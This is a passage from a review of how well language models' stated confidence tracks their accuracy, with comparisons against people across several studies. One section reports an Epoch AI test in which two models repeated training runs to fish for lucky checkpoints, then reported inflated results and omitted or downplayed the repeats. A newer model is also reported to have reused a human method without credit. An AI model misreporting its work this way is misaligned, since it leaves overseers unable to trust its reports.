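On medical questions, models' confidence has been a much poorer guide to their accuracy. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to reword 655 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams twice each, giving 1,965 questions including the originals. For each question, twelve models divided 100% confidence among the four options.

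Averaged over the models, confidence in the chosen answer was 76.1% when the answer was right and 74.4% when it was wrong. Llama-3-70B had the largest gap, at 5.9 points. The paper's summary lists GPT-4o's 5.4 points as the largest, which doesn't match its table. Qwen2-7B, a small model that got 46% right, was 2 points more confident when it was wrong.

The more accurate models tended to be less confident. GPT-3.5 got 49% right with a mean confidence of 82%, while GPT-4o got 74% right with a mean confidence of 63%. GPT-4o was underconfident overall, but its confidence did little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The reported averages and spreads imply an AUROC of about 0.60 if its confidence scores roughly followed a bell curve.

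The same models can contain more information about their errors than their stated confidence shows. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model replied with the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the token probability of the letter. The table shows results for five of the models.

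| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Both scores in each row are for the same answers, so differences in accuracy don't distort the comparison between them.

Bentegeac and colleagues then chose the cutoff for each score that best separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones. The model was right on 95% of the answers above the cutoff for stated confidence and 79% of those below it. With token probability, the figures were 98% and 66%. Someone who trusted every answer above the stated confidence cutoff would have accepted 26% of the model's errors, compared with 13% for the token probability cutoff. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the cutoffs using the same answers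 they used to calculate the results.

Token probability may not have this advantage in other uses. In this test, the model answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Michael and colleagues let their models reason before answering, and in most of their comparisons ECE was slightly lower for stated confidence than for token probability. The medical study also left out Claude and Gemini because their developers did not provide token probabilities at the time.

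### Tests on newer models

Lee's October 2026 case study includes more recent models, but only three short texts. These were students' handwritten answers to an extra-credit question on a biology exam, "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match the answers to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and state their confidence in each match. Random matching would get one of the three right on average.

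The table's second and third columns cover sessions in which Lee gave no background. The last column, the correlation between confidence and being right, also covers sessions with three other introductions to the task.

| Model | Right | Mean confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | about 0 |
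| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | about 0 |

Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the link between its confidence and accuracy was weak. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. A person who checked only these three models' least confident answers would see fewer of their errors than if they checked the same number of answers at random.

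Lee chose the texts because they go against stereotypes. The youngest writer's answer is the most formal, and the oldest writer's is about hockey tickets. The results are open to the same objection as a quiz of trick questions. Lee collected more than a thousand sessions, but they all used the same three texts, and the correlations depend heavily on which text was easiest for each model to place. Lee didn't give people the same task, so the study can't show whether they would have done better than the models.

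The results also depend on the format. Claude Fable 5 correctly placed the 17-year-old in 92% of sessions when it could choose from three labels, but in only 26% when Lee removed the labels and asked for an age. Three of the other models never placed the 17-year-old correctly when asked for an age.

Lee also told the models the right answers and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4, the least accurate model, used a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. A convincing explanation of an error is therefore no sign that a model is reliable. Each session started afresh, so this result doesn't show that the model failed to learn from its mistakes.

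Some newer models have done much better on a larger test. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter were about details that only someone who had been there could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The rest covered arithmetic, physical scenes and the exact wording of well-known books.

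On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random and always gives 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models tested did worse than this. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, each scoring 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score, at 0.367.

Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question, but it used the whole range of confidence, and its more confident answers were more often right. The mix of questions makes good resolution easier to achieve. A model can score well on resolution by giving high confidence to arithmetic and 25% to questions about kiosks, even if it is no more confident in its right arithmetic answers than in its wrong ones.

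### Good calibration with poor resolution

GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence in Lee's test was within about a point of its accuracy, but its confidence had no detectable link to which answers were right. Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows how both can be true:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

An analyst finds the first two parts, calibration error and resolution, by grouping answers by confidence. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, averaged over all answers. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the share of all answers that are right multiplied by the share that are wrong, so it doesn't depend on confidence.

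The speaker from the first section gave 80 answers at 90% confidence and got 80% of them right, and gave 20 at 60% confidence and got 60% right. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.1², or 0.008. Overall accuracy is 76%, so resolution is 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.16², or 0.0064. Uncertainty is 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.1824. The Brier score is therefore 0.008 − 0.0064 + 0.1824 = 0.184, as before.

If a model always states its overall accuracy as its confidence, its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, so a constant confidence of 89% would have scored 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.10. Its stated confidence also scored 0.10. Its calibration was acceptable, with an average error below 10 points, but by Brier score its stated confidence was no more useful than stating 89% for every question.

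*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared the stated confidence of small Qwen2.5 models with the agreement among ten sampled answers to each of 842 questions. The models got 28% of the questions right.

| Measure of confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
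| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had a better Brier score than stated confidence because it had twice the resolution, which more than made up for its worse calibration. Stated confidence had the lower ECE because, after calibration, most of its values were close to the models' overall accuracy.

The models' confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they asked for a number from 0 to 100, 87% of the replies were 90 or higher. Labels such as "fairly confident" correlated at only 0.13 with these numbers. The researchers also let the models pass on questions. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher.

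Developers can often correct a model's average overconfidence by rescaling its stated confidence, but this doesn't improve resolution. Improving resolution requires a better signal of which answers are wrong, which some of the training methods described earlier are designed to provide.

### Asking for confidence before the answer

One possible cause of overconfidence is that a model has just written the answer it is rating. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) separated rating from answering. They showed a model ten questions and asked only how many it could answer correctly. They used a separate prompt to ask for the answers.

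They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on science questions at high school, college and expert level. Asking separately helped most on the hard questions. On expert-level chemistry, where GPT-4o got just over a third right, its ECE fell from 0.485 to 0.161. Averaged over all nine combinations of subject and level, it fell from 0.232 to 0.132, a reduction of 43%. (The paper reports 58%, apparently because it swapped GPT-4o's averages with those of Claude 3 Sonnet.)

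The method often made calibration worse on easy questions, because it lowered confidence there too. Llama 3 70B got 90% of the college biology questions right with either method, but its ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171.

Asking about ten questions at once could by itself have lowered the model's confidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that students, too, were less confident about their total score than about individual answers. To check this, Xu and colleagues had the model answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right. The table compares the three methods for GPT-4o on 100 questions from SimpleQA.

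| When the model gave its confidence | Mean confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| With each answer | 87% | 31% |
| After answering ten questions | 78% | 36% |
| Without answering | 25% | 36% |

Most of the drop came from leaving out the answers. The model went from overconfident by 56 points to underconfident by 11. The paper gives an ECE of 0.06 for the last method, but this must be a mistake, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

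An estimate for ten questions can show that a topic is hard for the model, but not which of the ten answers to check. Xu and colleagues measured calibration but not resolution, so their results don't show whether asking first would help readers find individual errors. All three models date from 2024.

The researchers also found that models became more confident when told to answer as an expert and less confident when told to answer as a layperson, while their accuracy stayed about the same. A user who tells a chat system that it is a leading expert may therefore get more confident answers that are no more likely to be right.

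### Agents judging their own finished work

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. An agent's wrong verdict on its own work can be harmful because users may accept the whole result without checking the steps. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. For each task, they had a fresh copy of the same model estimate the chance of success, once before the work began and once after seeing the finished code.

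| Model | Tasks solved | Mean estimate afterward | AUROC before | AUROC afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Although the reviewers could read the finished code, they were overconfident by 34 to 55 points and were little better than chance at telling working code from failed code. They couldn't run the code, so an agent with access to tests might judge better.

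Estimates made before the work began had slightly better resolution for all three models, even though the reviewers had less information. None of the differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one task, the reviewer first gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know an exact setting name. After seeing the code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. Early estimates were not always better calibrated, however. Gemini's averaged 99%.

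The researchers also asked for estimates while the work was in progress. Confidence usually fell as the agent went on, but by about the same amount whether the task succeeded or failed, so the drop did not help the agent recognize failures. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's mean estimate had fallen to 17%, below its true success rate.

Telling a model reviewing code to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell almost equally on working and failed code, so the instruction made it more cautious but no better at spotting failures. Rescaling its ordinary estimates would have reduced expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on failed code, but there were so few tasks that this could be chance.

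In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were both overconfident about each other's code, so favoring their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex gave higher estimates to its own code than to Gemini's, but Gemini also preferred GPT's code to its own.

Agents can also overstate their results even when their own notes contradict their claims. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to invent a new post-training method. The benchmark was a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen.

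After adjusting for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and then reported inflated results. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both reports also overstated how new the methods were.

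The reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues studied misjudged whether code worked, whereas Sol and Fable recognized in their notes that the repeats would inflate their scores. Better calibration alone wouldn't fix this failure, because a report could still leave out the repeats. Epoch AI tested only one research problem, so its results can't show how often agents do this. But GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, made a similar omission when it based its work on a partial version of the human method, which it apparently remembered from its training, and didn't credit it.

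## People and models tested on the same questions

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI models probably hallucinate less than humans do, but in more surprising ways. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that he defined hallucination as "confidently saying something that's wrong", which is close to a confident false claim, although he set no threshold for confidence. The article also cites internal tests in which Claude 3.5 beat people on structured factual quizzes, but gives no figures. Amodei added that models still make errors in open-ended settings and that the industry has no standard definition of hallucination.

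A quiz score alone can't show whether a person or a model makes fewer confident errors. Suppose a person answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and expresses certainty about only 20 answers, four of which are wrong. A model answers 80 correctly but expresses certainty about all 100. The model makes half as many errors as the person (20 instead of 40) but five times as many confident errors (20 instead of four).

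To test Amodei's claim, researchers would have to count the high-confidence wrong answers that people and models gave to the same questions. They would also have to compare which questions each got wrong to test the part about surprise. The main comparisons report averages rather than counts of high-confidence errors, though some give enough detail for a rough estimate.

### Five tasks from one research team

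In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave people and chat systems the same five tasks between November 2023 and March 2025. They recruited 106 to 502 Americans for each task and used the most advanced free version of each chat system at the time.

Two of the tasks were to predict American football results and Oscar winners. In another, a drawing game, players had 15 seconds to guess what a rough sketch showed. The trivia questions were about whether a number was above or below a given value, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The actual number was 69, which is hard to find by searching. The last task used unpublished facts about an unnamed university, such as which of its sports teams had better grades.

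The people and models rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many of their answers were right. The table shows that estimate minus the true number, in percentage points, so a positive figure means overconfidence.

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football results | −2 | 1 | 9 | not tested | not tested |
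| Oscar winners | 7 | 7 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Drawings | 2 | 18 | 67 | not tested | not tested |
| Trivia | −8 | 15 | 30 | −5 | 2 |
| University facts | 4 | 22 | 12 | 3 | 11 |

The models changed between tasks. ChatGPT, for example, ran on GPT-3.5 for the predictions, GPT-4 for the drawings and GPT-4o for the other two tasks. The most extreme result came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which recognized 0.9 of 20 drawings on average and then estimated that it had recognized 14.4.

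People's average error in confidence was never more than 8 points, but averaging understates individual errors because one person's overconfidence cancels another's underconfidence. On the football task, people as a group were off by 2 points, while the typical person was off by 16 and ChatGPT by 9. Cash and colleagues therefore also compared the size of each person's and model's error, regardless of direction. By that measure, models did better than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, about equally well in four and worse in seven.

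This measure has its own bias. The researchers ran each model up to 100 times per task, which is more like testing one person repeatedly than testing 100 people, because runs of one model vary much less than people do. On the trivia task, the standard deviation of final estimates was 3.8 questions for people and 0.7 for ChatGPT.

Resolution depended more on the task than on who was answering. For people and both models, AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.79 on the drawings and between 0.52 and 0.58 on the university questions, where it was hardly better than chance. The clearest difference was on trivia, where AUROC was 0.65 for Sonnet and 0.50 for people.

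These figures pool all the answers in a group, which puts people at a disadvantage. If one person says 60% when fairly sure and another says 90%, pooling their answers makes it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones by confidence. When Cash and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each person and each run, people scored 0.57 on the university questions, higher than Sonnet and Haiku at 0.53. On trivia, people's score rose to 0.55 but stayed well below Sonnet's 0.66.

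### Whether only people adjusted afterward

The study became known for a different result, that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations after a task (Bittel, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University news release). Trent Cash, the lead author, gave the example of people who expect to get 18 answers right, get 15, and afterward guess that they got about 16.

The drawing game results fit this description, but the trivia results don't. In the drawing game, people's estimates were typically off by 3.0 drawings before playing and 2.4 afterward, while ChatGPT's typical error rose from 1.5 to 3.7 and Gemini's from 9.1 to 13.5. The table shows the trivia results as average numbers of questions out of 22.

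| | Estimate before | Right | Estimate after | Typical miss before | Typical miss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Sonnet and Haiku improved, unlike people. People's average estimate was almost perfect at first, but they then lowered it to below the 11 correct answers they could expect from tossing a coin. Luck accounts for part of their typical miss, since a person who knew they were guessing and said 11 would still have missed by about 1.9 questions on average.

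On the university questions, Haiku improved again and the other models got worse. People also improved, but the change was not quite statistically significant. Cash and colleagues describe Haiku as an exception, which the news release does not mention.

The changes may reflect a tendency to shift estimates in one direction rather than learning. People lowered their average estimate after all three of the tasks that included an estimate beforehand. Haiku lowered its estimate both times it took part, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs every time. A consistent shift can still help if it happens to correct the first estimate, since people started too high on the drawings and the university questions, and Sonnet started too low on the trivia. To show that people learn from experience, researchers would have to find that those who had done badly lowered their estimates more than those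 who had done well.

### Being sure too often

Cash and colleagues don't report how often people and models were wrong when they were sure. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to answering that question in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They wanted questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training, so they built 10,000 yes-or-no questions by applying rules of logic to facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, if the writer Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami, a program can derive that Murakami was influenced by Brautigan.

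Five models answered all the questions. More than 500 people answered ten each, from a set of 2,000 that the researchers had checked by hand. The table covers those 2,000 questions. Its last two columns are estimates from straight lines fitted to the answers.

| | Right | Mean confidence | Right when 100% sure | Right when 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 42% | 27% |
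| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 84% | 58% |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 92% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 84% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 64% | 60% |

People were overconfident by 4 points, and the models by 15 to 60. GPT-3.5 did worse than chance, so something about these questions must have systematically misled it.

People who said they were certain were wrong about 19% of the time, close to the one in five found in quiz experiments in the 1970s. Among the better models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were wrong about 16% of the time when they were certain, and o1 only 8%. People claimed certainty less often than the models did. They gave a confidence of exactly 50% for nearly 35% of their answers, while the models' confidence almost never fell that low.

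This matters for Amodei's claim because being sure more often leads to more confident errors unless the sure answers are also more reliable. In a follow-up experiment that used the same questions and showed people the models' answers, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1 together gave more than 90% confidence to about 63% of their answers. Roughly 22% of those were wrong, so confident errors made up about 14% of all the models' answers.

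Sun and colleagues don't give the matching figure for people, but their averages put an upper limit on it. If a third of the answers were at 50% confidence, few were lower and the mean was 70%, then at most about half could have been above 90%. Even then, about 12% of people's answers would have been confident errors, and the true figure is probably much lower. On this test of models from 2024 and earlier, people seem to have made fewer confident errors than the models, mainly because people were sure less often.

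The models' confidence was still informative, because accuracy fell steeply when a model was even slightly less than certain. GPT-4o was right on about 84% of the answers it was certain of, but only 58% of those it gave 90% confidence. Sun and colleagues call this a strong form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know least about a subject to overrate themselves most.

The same steep fall also means that a small drop in GPT-4o's confidence was very informative. The correlation between confidence and being right was about 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.22 for people. Pooling the answers of hundreds of people again puts people at a disadvantage in this comparison, so it shows only that these models' resolution was not clearly worse than people's. A reader who knew GPT-4o's record could have treated its 90% as a warning, but most readers would take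 it at face value.

### General knowledge about Japan

A comparison from March 2026 was more favorable to people. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues, 2026), 87 Japanese speakers answered 60 questions about Japan, and GPT-4 answered the same questions 87 times. The researchers used three question formats. For example, they could ask what the largest lake in Japan is, offer four lakes to choose from, or ask whether Lake Biwa is the largest.

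| | Right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, yes or no | 73% | 78% | 57% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | 87% | 96% | 91% | 0.73 |
| People, four choices | 73% | 77% | 51% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4, four choices | 88% | 96% | 99% | 0.40 |
| People, open question | 52% | 74% | 36% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4, open question | 78% | 96% | 85% | 0.78 |

GPT-4 answered more questions correctly than people did in every format. But people usually had doubts when they were wrong, especially on open questions, where their mean confidence in a wrong answer was 36%, compared with 85% for GPT-4. On questions with four choices, GPT-4 was slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

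Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacks robust metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge. This conclusion is stronger than the AUROC figures support, since GPT-4 and people did about equally well on the yes-or-no and open questions. Most of the difference comes from the four-choice format, where GPT-4 missed only two or three of the 20 questions in a typical run and its accuracy hardly varied between runs. It probably got the same few questions wrong each time, so a different set of 20 could have given a different result.

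These figures don't show whether people or GPT-4 made more confident errors. With four choices, GPT-4 was wrong on about 12 of 100 answers. Because its mean confidence in those wrong answers was 99%, it must have given at least nine in ten of them with 90% confidence or higher, so it made about 11 confident errors. People were wrong on 27 of 100 answers, and their mean confidence in those was 51%. They could have made anywhere from no confident errors to about 15. Yoshizawa and colleagues have published every answer with its confidence, so anyone could count the confident errors.

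People took the test in the autumn of 2023, but the researchers ran GPT-4 in December 2025, when much newer models were available. GPT-4 answered each question without access to the earlier ones, while people answered the open questions first and then questions on the same subjects in the other formats.

### Why the comparisons disagree

People were better calibrated than every model that Sun and colleagues tested, and better calibrated than GPT-4 on the questions about Japan. But Cash and colleagues found that both Claude models had smaller calibration errors than the typical person. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

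The task has a large effect on calibration. Cash and colleagues' participants, recruited by the same method, were underconfident by 8 points on trivia and overconfident by 7 on the Oscars. Daniel Oppenheimer, a co-author, told Bittel that if he had asked for the population of London, the AI would have looked it up and given a perfect answer with perfect confidence. The researchers deliberately avoided such questions, so their results describe how people and models behave when neither can easily find the answer, which is only part of what people use chat systems for.

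The choice of model matters about as much. On the trivia task, Gemini 1.5 Flash was overconfident by 30 points and Sonnet 3.5 underconfident by 5, so two researchers who each tested only one of these models would have reached opposite conclusions about "AI". Lee found that models also differed reliably in average confidence when matching texts to ages, and concluded that a stated confidence mainly indicated which model had given it.

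Researchers also asked people and models for their confidence in different ways. Sun and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, explain their answer and list the facts behind it before rating their confidence. People only had to choose yes or no and give a probability. The experiments on asking for confidence beforehand suggest that writing out an argument for an answer may raise a model's confidence in it.

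Measured overconfidence depended on how the models were asked for their confidence, even when their answers stayed the same. Sun and colleagues also asked each model for the probability that its facts were correct and the probability that its reasoning was correct. When they multiplied the two, GPT-4o's overconfidence on the full set of questions fell from 30 points to 24.

Cash and colleagues based most of their results on estimates of the total number of correct answers. Such estimates tend to be lower than confidence in single answers would imply, as they were for Gerd Gigerenzer's students. Comparing people's estimated totals with a model's confidence in each answer would by itself make the model look worse, but none of these three studies did that.

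In some studies, people could earn money. Cash and colleagues paid a cent or two for each right answer and up to ten cents for an accurate estimate. Sun and colleagues used a rule that gave people the best chance of winning $5 if they reported their confidence honestly. A computer drew a random number between 0 and 100%. If the number was below the person's stated confidence, they won $5 for a right answer. If it was above, they won $5 with a probability equal to the number.

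Someone with a 70% chance of being right might claim 90%. If the computer then draws 80%, they have a 70% chance of winning, but an honest claim would have given them an 80% chance. Claiming too little can lower their chance of winning in the same way. The models had no such reward, and telling them in a prompt that they could win money would not be equivalent. Payment probably explains only part of the difference, since people in experiments in the 1970s accepted real bets based on their overconfident odds.

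### Whether the errors fall in the same places

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) makes the fullest case for the second half of Amodei's remark, about surprise. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing. Schneier and Sanders argue that a language model's mistakes, by contrast, seem to come at random times and on any subject. A model may be as likely to say that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong, and it will sound equally confident either way.

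The argument concerns security as well as psychology, because institutions have built their checks around human error. Casinos rotate dealers because people get careless after repeating a task for too long, and hospitals count surgical instruments so that none are left inside a patient. Checks designed for tired or ignorant people may not catch errors that follow a different pattern. The essay gives examples but no measurements, and its authors accept that some model errors look quite human, such as naming a familiar place when asked about an obscure one.

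An early informal test found more overlap between human and model errors than the argument implies. In *Who believes more myths about humans*, a 2023 blog post, Ethan Mollick gave ChatGPT 48 popular myths about psychology. It got 85% right, compared with 50% for psychology students near the end of their degree in an earlier study. Most of these students believed every myth that ChatGPT got wrong, including the idea that students learn best when teaching matches their "learning style", which 95% of them believed.

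The score is less impressive than it sounds, because every statement on the list was supposed to be false, so a model that always answered "false" would have scored 100%. Mollick also thought some of ChatGPT's supposed errors were defensible.

Mollick then tested ChatGPT on a list of 23 statements about the brain and learning. It got three wrong, all among the four that education professionals had most often got wrong. If its errors had fallen at random, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 440. The list was short and the model is now old, but at least on widely believed myths, a model trained on human writing made the same mistakes that people often make.

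Cash and colleagues measured the overlap more systematically. For each question, they calculated the share of people who answered correctly and the share of a model's runs that did, then correlated the two across questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same questions were hard for people and the model, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Task | Accuracy of people and models | Accuracy of pairs of models |
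|---|---|---|
| Drawings | 0.87 (ChatGPT), 0.52 (Gemini) | 0.59 |
| Trivia | 0.05 to 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.82 |
| University facts | 0.50 to 0.71 | 0.45 to 0.69 |

In the drawing game, people and ChatGPT struggled with the same sketches. They were also overconfident about the same ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Agreement is perhaps most likely on this kind of task, because a bad drawing is hard for anyone to recognize.

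On trivia, people's results and the model's were almost unrelated. People's accuracy was close to chance, so differences between questions may have reflected luck more than knowledge, and a model's results would have had little reason to match them. The correlations are also imprecise because there were few questions. The measured correlation of 0.87 on 20 drawings is compatible with a true value between about 0.7 and 0.95, and the 0.21 on 22 trivia questions is compatible with one between slightly below zero and nearly 0.6.

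The last column suggests that model errors are not random. Most pairs of models in the trivia task had trouble with similar questions, which random errors would not produce across models from different companies. People did not have trouble with the same questions, so model errors can surprise people and still follow a pattern. A user who asks a second chat system may therefore get the same mistake.

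Sun and colleagues report much lower figures. The correlation between people's confidence and the models' was only 0.08, and for accuracy it was 0.18. Sun and colleagues take the figure for confidence as a sign that people and models are unsure about different questions. But these numbers are not comparable with the ones from Cash and colleagues, because they seem to come from single answers instead of averages for each question. (Sun and colleagues mark a correlation of 0.034 as significant at the 0.1% level, which would take more than 9,000 data points, and there were only 2,000 questions.)

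Correlations between single answers are low even when people and models find exactly the same questions hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. People and a model each have a 90% chance of getting an easy one right and a 50% chance of getting a hard one right. Averaged over many people and many runs, their accuracy on each question would match perfectly, with a correlation of 1. If a researcher instead paired one person's answer with one run of the model on each question, chance would hide most of the agreement:

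correlation = variance of difficulty ÷ variance of single answers = 0.04 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.19

That is almost exactly the 0.18 that Sun and colleagues found for accuracy. The low figure for confidence is harder to interpret, because it also reflects how differently people use the scale. Their result may mean that people and models find different questions hard, but noisy data could equally produce it even if they mostly find the same questions hard. Averaging the answers to each question before correlating them would help show which explanation is right, although the averages would still be noisy with only a few people per question.

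Schneier and Sanders also argue that models sound just as sure when they are wrong, which some results support and others don't. On the four-choice questions about Japan, GPT-4 was no less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. On the open questions, its mean confidence fell from 96% when it was right to 85% when it was wrong, a drop that a reader could easily miss. People's mean confidence fell by 38 points.

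### Newer models and human experts

Almost all of these results come from models released between 2022 and early 2025. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included one human volunteer in their July 2026 test of 15 models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The volunteer answered all 200 questions in one session, with internet access and exactly one minute per question.

The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, with a Brier score of 0.105. Opus and Gemini scored practically the same, at 0.103, and the other 13 models did worse. Gemini got more questions right than the volunteer, 82.7%, but the volunteer's confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemini would have scored 0.143 by stating 83% every time, and its actual confidence improved on that by 0.04. The volunteer would have scored 0.208 by always stating 71%, and improved on that by 0.10.

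Internet access may explain some of this. A quarter of the questions asked for exact words from well-known books, and the volunteer got 56% of these right. Someone searching for a passage knows whether they have found it or have run out of time and are guessing. Several models, mostly from OpenAI, lost points on the same questions because they refused to reproduce copyrighted text, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. One volunteer can't represent people in general, so the test shows that the best models of early 2026 can match a careful person on calibration, but not whether they would beat most people.

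Cash and colleagues point out that such studies are also unbalanced because companies release only their best models, while researchers usually recruit ordinary members of the public. A fairer study would compare leading models with people who know the subject well.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists’ Support* (2026) compared the accuracy of nine models with that of physicians on questions about diagnosing and treating breast cancer. On the diagnostic problems, attending physicians had a mean score of 2.81, and the models ranged from 2.35 for ChatGLM to 3.00 for GPT-4o mini. None of the differences between models and physicians was statistically significant, but the samples were small, so this doesn't prove they were equally good.

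The scores don't show whether the doctors or the models were more confident in their wrong answers. In the earlier study of climate scientists, statisticians and investment professionals, experts were at least as confident as nonexperts when they were wrong, so it isn't safe to assume that the doctors had more doubts than the models.

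## How people judge whether to believe a model's answer

People reading a chatbot's answer usually can't see the model's token probabilities and rarely know how often it has been right on similar questions. They have to judge the answer by its text, what they already know and what they believe about AI. Magnus (2024), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem.

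People also tend to believe what they read. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock asked people and language models to judge whether messages were true. People called 59% to 64% of the messages true but were right only 50% to 53% of the time, little better than chance.

This truth bias causes fewer errors when most messages are true. Suppose a reader can't tell true messages from false ones and calls 62% of them true. If half of the messages are true, the reader is right 50% of the time. If 90% are true, the reader is right about 60% of the time, and someone who believed every message would be right 90% of the time. Believing a model by default therefore works well on questions it nearly always gets right but badly on those it often gets wrong, and the reader may not know which kind they have asked.

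### Trusting too much and trusting the wrong answers

A reader may trust a model too much overall, or may trust the particular answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 76 are right.

| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 76 | 24 |
| Rejects 25 answers at random | 57 | 18 |
| Rejects 25 answers, mostly wrong ones | 68 | 7 |

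A general warning that chatbots make mistakes might make the first reader behave like the second, who accepts six fewer errors but also rejects 19 right answers. Only the third reader has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

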